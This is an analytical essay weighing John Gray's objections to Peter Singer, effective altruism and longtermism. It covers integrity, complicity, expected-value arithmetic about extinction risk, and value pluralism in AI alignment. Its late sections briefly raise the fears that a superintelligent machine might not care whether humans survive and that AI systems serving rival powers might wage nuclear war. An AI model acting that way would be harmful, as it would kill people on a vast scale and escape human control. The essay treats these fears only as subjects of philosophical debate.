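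According to Schultz's review, *The Point of View of the Universe* holds that an intuition is most reliable if it seems self-evident after careful reflection, other careful thinkers independently agree, and there is no plausible explanation of why people hold it that has nothing to do with its truth. The egoist's intuition fails the last condition, because evolution would have favoured creatures that put themselves first whether or not they had good reason to. Believing that a stranger's good matters as much as one's own brings no such evolutionary advantage. De Lazari-Radek and Singer suggest that we grasp this truth through the same general ability to reason that we use in advanced mathematics.

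They admit that the argument could fail. If moral reasoning evolved separately from mathematical reasoning, natural selection would probably have removed an ability to see truths that disadvantage those who act on them. They also accept that explaining a belief this way casts doubt on it but doesn't show it to be false. The same explanation applies to a parent's belief that his own child comes first, and many people will be surer of that belief than of any theory about how reason evolved. In a note, Gray complains that the 2014 book neglects Sidgwick's research into life after death, but he doesn't discuss its argument about evolution.

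Gray also says that Singer must regard most people who have ever lived as irrational. According to an earlier essay on Singer in The New York Review of Books, some of his writings take a milder view, on which his principle tells us what morality requires but not necessarily what we have most reason to do. A person who kept her money would then be acting wrongly but not irrationally. Gray's charge fits the 2014 book better, because that book presents the impartial view as the rational one.

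The dualism would be a problem for Singer even if pluralism were false. Sidgwick thought that pleasure was the only ultimate good, so his two principles share a single scale and differ only over whose pleasure counts. The dualism gives little support to Gray's claim that a good life need not maximise anything, because Sidgwick's egoist still maximises his own pleasure.

Gray also objects to Sidgwick's phrase "the point of view of the Universe", saying that without a God the universe has no point of view. That is true, but Sidgwick qualified the phrase with "if I may say so" and used it to mean an impartial point of view. A judge can be impartial between two strangers without believing that a God is watching. A stronger objection, which does depend on pluralism, would be that even an impartial judge may lack a common measure for the goods at stake.

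### Williams on integrity

Gray takes his next argument from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who held that people cannot judge their attachments from completely outside their own lives, and that trying to do so would alienate them from the projects that give their lives meaning. In one of Williams's examples, a man called George can take a job in a chemical weapons factory. He hates the work, but taking the job would lead to better consequences than refusing it. Williams thought that a theory on which George should simply take the job misses something important about his relation to his own actions.

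Singer does not appear to have published a reply to Gray, but he answered Williams in a lecture at Oxford a few weeks after the review. *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism* (Singer, 2015) says that some effective altruists are close to being "living refutations" of Williams. Matt Wage, for example, turned down a graduate place in philosophy at Oxford and took a job on Wall Street, where he earned enough to give away a six-figure sum. Singer argues that doing the most good is itself a project, so people who adopt it are living by their own values.

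Gray had already met a version of this reply in Singer's book. He answers that such people still have to treat their lives as means to the greatest good, even if they find them fulfilling. Wise's decision about children illustrates this. She badly wanted to be a parent but thought it would be immoral, and she changed her mind partly because she would be "of more use to the world" as a mother than as "a broken-down altruist". It would be troubling if that were her only reason for having a child. More likely, she wanted a child for the usual reasons and needed the argument to give herself permission. If so, people can live this way, as Singer says, but Gray is right that the theory gives an odd account of why such choices are permissible.

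McMahan thinks Williams's objection from integrity proves too much. If my projects can excuse me from saving a stranger, why don't they also permit me to kill one when that would help my projects just as much? Gray could reply that a person's projects can limit the duty to help others but not the duty not to kill them. Many people believe this, but Williams's point about integrity doesn't establish it, so Gray needs a separate account of why killing is worse than letting die.

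Gray also considers two-level utilitarianism, a more sophisticated version that he calls a "split-level" theory. On this view, people should have the habits and motives that produce the most good overall, and may then act on them without calculating. Parents who love their children without calculating probably raise happier ones than parents who keep checking whether their time would do more good elsewhere, so by this theory parents should love their children and stop checking. Gray replies that their special concern is still only a concession to human weakness under the theory. His reply is partly unfair, because a motive that people should have according to the theory is not a moral lapse by its own standard. But the motive still matters only for its results, and a parent may reasonably think that this is the wrong reason to value it.

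De Lazari-Radek and Singer also argue that a utilitarian should advocate a lower standard of giving if asking for more would put people off. Singer once proposed that people earning less than $105,000 give one per cent of their income. This is sensible campaigning, but it means that the public standard may differ from the one the theory supports.

These objections concern a person's relation to her own life, so they would hold even if all goods could be measured on one scale. Pluralism adds a reason why her commitments might not fit into the calculation. If friendship and the general good can't be ranked against each other, someone who stays with a friend in trouble hasn't necessarily chosen the lesser good.

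### The guards at Auschwitz

Singer's hardest case concerns guards at Auschwitz who correctly believed that someone else would take their place if they refused to serve. Aleteia's *What Charity Without God Looks Like* (2015) quotes the passage more fully than Gray does. Singer's view of complicity implies that a guard did nothing wrong if his refusal would only have brought in a replacement, perhaps a more brutal one. Singer acknowledges that many people will reject this implication, but concludes that strictly utilitarian effective altruists would have to accept it for at least some of the guards.

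Gray adds that, for Singer, anyone who disagrees is mistaken. This goes beyond the sentence Gray quotes, which is about strict utilitarians, and Singer doesn't require effective altruists to be utilitarians. But Singer is himself a utilitarian, so the implication is a fair objection to his own theory. Gray thinks people who would refuse to serve, even to prevent greater suffering, have made no error of reasoning. They are refusing to take part in something they believe is wrong in itself.

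This argument doesn't depend on pluralism and fits awkwardly with it. A Christian or a follower of Kant could hold the same prohibition and be a value monist. But Gray thinks even universal evils can conflict, and if a guard's refusal would lead to more cruelty, there is an evil on each side. Pluralism can explain why refusing is reasonable, but it doesn't show that staying to reduce the cruelty would be wrong. To condemn the guard who stays, Gray needs an absolute prohibition, which has to come from a source other than pluralism.

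### Comte's church and Gray's forecast

Gray ended the review by predicting that effective altruism would be remembered, like Auguste Comte's church of positivism, as a folly of philosophy. Comte, the nineteenth-century French philosopher who coined the word "altruism", founded the church, and its members followed daily rituals that included touching the parts of the skull phrenologists associated with altruism. He believed that ethics could become a science and that its problems had objective answers. Gray saw the same confidence in Singer, though Comte relied on emotion and Singer distrusts it.

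For a time this looked plausible. Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's richest donors, turned out to have stolen $8 billion from the customers of his cryptocurrency business. In The New Republic's *What Happened to Effective Altruism?*, the philosopher David Edmonds calls the case terrible publicity but thinks the movement is recovering. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building Sustainable Momentum* reports that engagement with its programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20 to 25 per cent in 2025. The Centre is reporting on its own programmes, but its admission of two years of decline makes the reported growth more believable.

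The movement's prospects improved further when the AI company Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company's seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. According to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism.

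Not all of this money can be counted as the movement's. Most of it is still only promised, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Stock (2026), in *Effective Altruism's big payday*, notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denies any current affiliation with the movement. But even hostile critics now complain of its influence. Shultz (2026) does so in the title of *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, and Crary (2026), in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, describes effective altruism as a "ubiquitous" tradition in philanthropy. Comte's movement also had a heyday, when it influenced George Eliot and Herbert Spencer, so Gray could still prove right in the long run. But effective altruism is much richer and better known now than when he wrote its obituary eleven years ago.

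## Gray on humanity's far future and on artificial intelligence

Some effective altruists give money to prevent human extinction rather than to help people they can identify. Gray (2017) doubted that this made sense in *Dear Google, please solve death*, a New Statesman review of a book about people who hope to escape death through technology. He called effective altruism little more than a rehash of Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. He also mentioned the fear, held by the philosopher Nick Bostrom among others, that a super-intelligent machine might not care whether humans survive. He asked why it is more rational to reduce "a hypothetical risk to the species" than to make living people happier.

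In his 2023 interview with Tyler Cowen, Gray criticised effective altruists' far-reaching forecasts and described a future he thought no sum of human well-being could justify. Elsewhere, he denied that humanity can act at all, though he wasn't discussing longtermism. He doesn't argue in either place that longtermism should be rejected because goods are incommensurable, so that connection is largely a reconstruction from his other work.

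### The longtermist calculation

Longtermists answer Gray's question with arithmetic. Suppose, purely for illustration, that if humanity avoids extinction soon, eight billion people will live in each century for the next hundred thousand years. That makes 8 trillion future lives. Suppose also that some project would cut the risk of extinction by one in a million. The expected number of lives it saves is the number at stake multiplied by the change in probability:

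8,000,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000,000

*The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) explains expected value with a lottery ticket. A 1 per cent chance of winning £300 has an expected value of £3, although the ticket, like the project, will probably achieve nothing.

Whether 8 million expected lives is a good return depends on what the project costs and what else the money could do. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) uses insecticide-treated bednets as its benchmark, at about $4,000 per life saved. If the project to reduce extinction risk cost $1 billion, the same money spent on nets would save 250,000 people, so the project would do 32 times as much good in expectation. It would still do more good than the nets if it cut the risk by only one in 30 million.

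Longtermists usually work with much larger populations. Greaves and her co-authors assume a 0.1 per cent chance that humanity lasts for the billion years that the Earth stays habitable. With ten billion people per century, that gives 100 trillion expected lives. Greaves and MacAskill use that figure as their most cautious estimate. Their main estimate is 10²⁴ lives, which allows for the settlement of other planets and for conscious digital beings.

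The choice of estimate matters, because on the cautious figure, searching for the remaining large asteroids does far less good per dollar than bednets. Spending on the safety of artificial intelligence still does far more good than bednets, but only if $1 billion would cut the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000. Greaves and MacAskill think this assumption is conservative, though they admit that no hard quantitative evidence supports it.

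Most of what we do today makes no predictable difference in a thousand years, but reducing the risk of extinction can. Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a golf ball on a windy green, which rolls back and forth until it drops into a hole and stays there. Extinction is one such hole, so an action that makes it less likely can have effects that don't fade.

Long before the word "longtermism" was in use, Parfit (1984) asked readers of *Reasons and Persons* to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war ends human history. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater. With a population of eight billion, the first war kills about 7.9 billion people. The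 second also kills the other 80 million and prevents the 8 trillion future lives in the illustration. If the survivors of the first war would have recovered, the difference between the two wars is about a thousand times the difference between peace and the first war.

### Is a future worth the sum of its lives?

The calculation gives every future life the same value and counts nothing else, but Gray thinks wild nature matters too. When Cowen asked him on Conversations with Tyler where he would direct a billion dollars, he chose the conservation of threatened animals and their environments. He described two possible worlds. One has 100 billion people, whose lives are in most respects well worth living, and no other species. The other has far fewer people and a thriving biosphere. Gray said he was not "trying to judge this because I'm not a utilitarian", but he agreed with John Stuart Mill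 that a world without wild nature would be barren and almost not worth living in.

So he compares the two worlds without adding up what is in them, which a pluralist can consistently do. If the second world held one billion people living equally well, someone who counted only human well-being would have to say that it contained a hundredth of the value of the first. Gray can disagree without saying how many human lives a rainforest is worth.

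But Mill's remark makes the example less useful to Gray than it looks. If life without wild nature is barely worth living, the 100 billion people are not living well, and a utilitarian would avoid their world too. The example tests utilitarianism only if those people flourish and the loss of other species still makes their world worse, as many of us would say it does. Even then, a utilitarian could count the animals' well-being too, as Bentham would have wanted.

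The experiment also compares two worlds that both contain people, whereas the calculation compares a future with people to one without them, so someone who prefers fewer humans and more tigers can still want to stop an asteroid that would kill everyone. Gray would have a more direct objection if he thought human survival was on balance bad for life on Earth, because it would then be unclear whether the 8 million lives counted as a benefit. He told Cowen that humans had coarsened the biosphere through mass extinctions, but he did not say he would welcome human extinction.

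Greaves and MacAskill have a reply to non-utilitarians like Gray. They use a utilitarian sum to keep the argument simple and then relax its assumptions. They say that a person may have special duties and some freedom to pursue her own projects, but that these matter less when the stakes are very high. If one option is vastly better than the others, violates no serious moral prohibition and requires fairly little sacrifice from her, she ought to choose it or something nearly as good. They point out that most people accept restrictions on ordinary freedoms in wartime for a similar reason.

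This could sound like the reasoning Isaiah Berlin feared when he listed the happiness of future generations among the ideals for which people had been sacrificed. Greaves and MacAskill consider whether a good enough future could have justified the guillotine. They think not, because prohibitions on such acts are absolute or nearly so, and because France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror. Only the first reason would reassure Berlin, since the second will not move a revolutionary who believes there is no other way.

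Parfit also noticed that people who see little value in the mere sum of happiness could accept his view of the two wars. They might care most about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world community, and believe that the highest achievements lie ahead. Gray also cares about several goods, but he doesn't share that belief about the future. He told Cowen that scientific knowledge generally accumulates, while gains in ethics and politics are fragile, and that civilisations that collapse can lose both. And if nobody can rank Beckett against Shakespeare, it is hard to say that the drama of the year 3000 will be better than ours. But a pluralist can still think it a great loss if nobody ever writes another play, even if no future play would be better than *King Lear*.

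Incommensurability causes more difficulty for the claim that far-future benefits are "many times" greater than near-future ones. Greaves and MacAskill call an option near-best if it goes most of the way from no benefit to the greatest benefit available. This definition requires a scale on which distances are meaningful, and Gray denies that we have one for goods of very different kinds.

They discuss a version of this problem in which there are many reasonable ways to assign probabilities and values, and one option beats another only if it does so on all of them. They think that work on extinction and AI would pass this test too, though they find this less clear than the case with exact numbers. With the illustrative figures, a little imprecision doesn't change the result. Suppose there is no exact rate of exchange between a life saved now and a future life, and that reasonable people count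 one present life as worth anything from one to ten future ones. Even at ten to one, the 8 million future lives are worth 800,000 present ones, against 250,000 for the bednets. Parfit's imprecise equality is therefore of little use to Gray here, because the gap is too large. He needs the stronger claim that no number of future lives, or of small chances of saving them, can outweigh certain present goods.

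Some philosophers do hold such a view, denying that tiny expected benefits to a great many people can add up to outweigh a large benefit to one person. Karri Heikkinen, replying to an earlier version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, argues that strong longtermism depends on rejecting such views and is less robust than Greaves and MacAskill claim. The 2021 version of their paper gives the example of a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, who may be obliged to go even though his effect on any one person's prospects is minute. They concede in a note that he isn't passing up a chance to save many identified people, whereas a donor who turned away from a present emergency might be. Refusing to add up tiny benefits is probably the best way to develop Gray's question about living human beings, but it owes little to pluralism, since someone who thought pleasure was the only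 good could also refuse to add it up across people.

Greaves and MacAskill's conclusion is narrower than the name "strong longtermism" suggests. They aren't sure it would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the most valuable work to improve the far future. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney distinguish the minimal view that the standard arguments establish from a more expansive one, and don't firmly conclude which is more plausible. A pluralist could accept the minimal view and still support spending most public money on hospitals, theatres and national parks.

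### Forecasting over millions of years

Gray's objection to long-range forecasts would apply even if everyone agreed on what made a future good. He told Cowen that he would not choose a cause by extrapolating millions of years ahead, because such forecasts are far too speculative, and called them "very unsound ways of moral reasoning". He would look ahead fifty or a hundred years at most. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that the far future begins a hundred years from now, which is about the limit of how far Gray would look.

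They answer that expected value is a method for people who don't know what will happen. Nobody needs to predict what the year 50,000 will be like to think that humans may be alive then and that an asteroid could prevent it. If Gray thinks there is a 50% chance that no future people will exist, their expected number falls only by half. To make the far future negligible, he would have to be almost certain that it will be short or empty, which is itself a bold forecast.

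Gray is more doubtful about plans that depend on institutions lasting. In the 1980s he met Californians who had arranged for a company to freeze their bodies after death until science could revive them, which they expected to happen in about a century. He asked them why the company, the power supply and the law of contract would survive the next hundred years, given that the previous hundred or so had included two world wars and the Depression, and they had not thought about it.

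One longtermist proposal raises the same question. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a society could set up a fund, let it grow and spend it when a good opportunity arises, perhaps centuries later. They consider the question, citing the King's School in Canterbury, which dates from 597, and Benjamin Franklin's bequests to Boston and Philadelphia, which paid out after two hundred years. They regard a 2 per cent annual risk of failure as pessimistic. At that rate a fund has about a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century, but they expect investment returns to more than make up for the losses. Gray complains that economists base nearly everything on the last 300 years, a tiny part of the human past. His complaint seems fair here, since the returns they cite come from 1870 to 2015.

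Longtermists may also misjudge what would help. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who would probably have overlooked the value of science and might have tried to spread Christianity by force. Greaves and MacAskill reply that people can only act on the evidence they have, and can allow for possibilities they haven't thought of. If so, the medieval longtermists would not have been irrational, but they would still have harmed the people they forced to convert. Preventing extinction is safer in this respect than promoting a particular creed or constitution, since it leaves later generations free to correct our mistakes.

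Greaves and MacAskill are more worried about very small probabilities. Suppose you can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million people in expectation, but if you take it, the thousand will almost certainly die and nobody will be saved. Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most likely ways their argument could fail. They reply that a government spending billions can change the risk of catastrophe by more, perhaps one in 100,000, and that nobody calls it fanatical to wear a cycle helmet against a one-in-a-million danger. For a single donor giving $10,000, the chance of making the difference may be nearer one in ten billion, and Gray's distrust of speculative reasoning is most persuasive when the odds are that long.

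### Who would do the choosing?

Greaves and MacAskill write that humanity today is like an imprudent teenager whose choices will shape the rest of their life. Gray thinks such talk rests on a category error because the human species, unlike a teenager, can't make decisions and is no more an agent than any other species. He told Cowen that humanity "doesn't do anything", and said that he discusses the point in *The New Leviathans* in connection with Thomas Hobbes, who thought that only individuals exist. According to Gray, there are only many human beings with different traditions and ways of life, and even a single person has conflicting purposes.

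The comparison with a teenager is only an illustration, though, and the argument doesn't depend on it. Greaves and MacAskill address societies with budgets, a philanthropist with money to give and a graduate choosing a career. They also describe a case in which one public body acted without humanity as a whole having to decide anything. In 1996 NASA began a survey to find asteroids that might hit the Earth, and by 2012 it had spent $71 million and tracked more than 90 per cent of those at least a kilometre wide in near-Earth orbit.

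Asteroids are an easy case because one country can do the searching for everybody. Artificial intelligence is harder because a laboratory that holds back may fall behind one that doesn't. In *The human era is ending*, Gray (2023) accepts that AI threatens humankind but sees no "species-wide agent" that could guide it, because commercial and military rivals will press on. After Elon Musk and thousands of others signed an open letter in March 2023 demanding that AI laboratories pause their work, Gray answered that "there is no chance of any pause". A single company might still pause on its own, but that would count against his wording more than his reasoning, because its rivals could carry on.

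His reasoning is open to question, because rivals can agree on limits without becoming one agent. According to The New York Review of Books, warnings that nuclear war could cause famine and human extinction helped move Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev to negotiate cuts in their arsenals. The two men held different conceptions of the good but had a common interest in avoiding destruction, which is the basis of Gray's own modus vivendi. An agreement on AI might be much harder to enforce, since more countries and companies would have to comply, and Gray can reasonably doubt that they would. But that doubt is about enforcement, and his claim that humanity does not exist as an agent doesn't support it.

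### Problems that technology cannot solve

Gray returned to the subject in April 2026 with *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it*, a New Statesman review of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. He still saw no "we" that could halt the technology. He was less worried about extinction than many longtermists. He described a nuclear exchange between AI systems serving rival powers, which would kill billions but would probably destroy the machines before it destroyed the species. Gray therefore expects something closer to Parfit's war that kills 99% of people than to the one that kills everyone.

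Most of what Gray says about values in the review concerns a business plan that Hassabis wrote with his colleague Mustafa Suleyman. In Mallaby's summary, they wrote that society's problems had grown too complex for human brains and organisations, and that artificial general intelligence was the solution. One of the problems was how to stabilise capitalism after the financial crisis of 2008. Gray points out that socialists, populists and environmentalists saw the crisis as evidence that we needed a different economic system. For them, a machine that stabilised the old one would have made matters worse.

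Gray adds that rising divorce rates may be a sign of family breakdown or of women's greater freedom. Normalising assisted dying, he says, might improve a society by increasing autonomy and reducing suffering, or harm it by devaluing lives that others consider not worth living. He concludes that deciding what counts as a problem is a value judgement, and that conflicts of values "are not technically soluble problems".

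Gray is applying his pluralism to AI here, and he is right about what made AlphaFold, DeepMind's best-known scientific success, possible. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and biologists can check its predictions against the real shapes. There is no comparable test for whether a society has the right number of divorces. But Gray's examples also involve questions of fact. People who disagree about assisted dying often disagree about whether legalising it puts pressure on disabled or elderly patients, and better evidence could change some minds. The plan also mentioned feeding a growing population, which almost everyone wants. Gray can reasonably say that some disagreement would remain whatever the evidence, but how much would remain is partly an empirical question.

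Some people who work on AI already assume that people will keep disagreeing about values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher then at DeepMind, argued that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to discover the true morality and build it into machines. He considers three ways to find such principles: looking for ones that different traditions already share, such as human rights; asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society; and combining people's views through a procedure such as voting.

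Gabriel's approach offers a way to decide how an AI system should behave while people still disagree about values, much as an election produces a government without proving its voters right. It does not refute Gray, because it does not try to show that either side is correct. Gray would probably repeat his objection to John Rawls, that reasonable people also disagree about what is fair. Supporters and opponents of assisted dying can both appeal to human rights, one side to autonomy and the other to the protection of life. A vote would settle how the system behaves, but the losers would still have to live with a system that follows principles they reject. How bad that is depends a good deal on whether they can use a different system or win the next vote.
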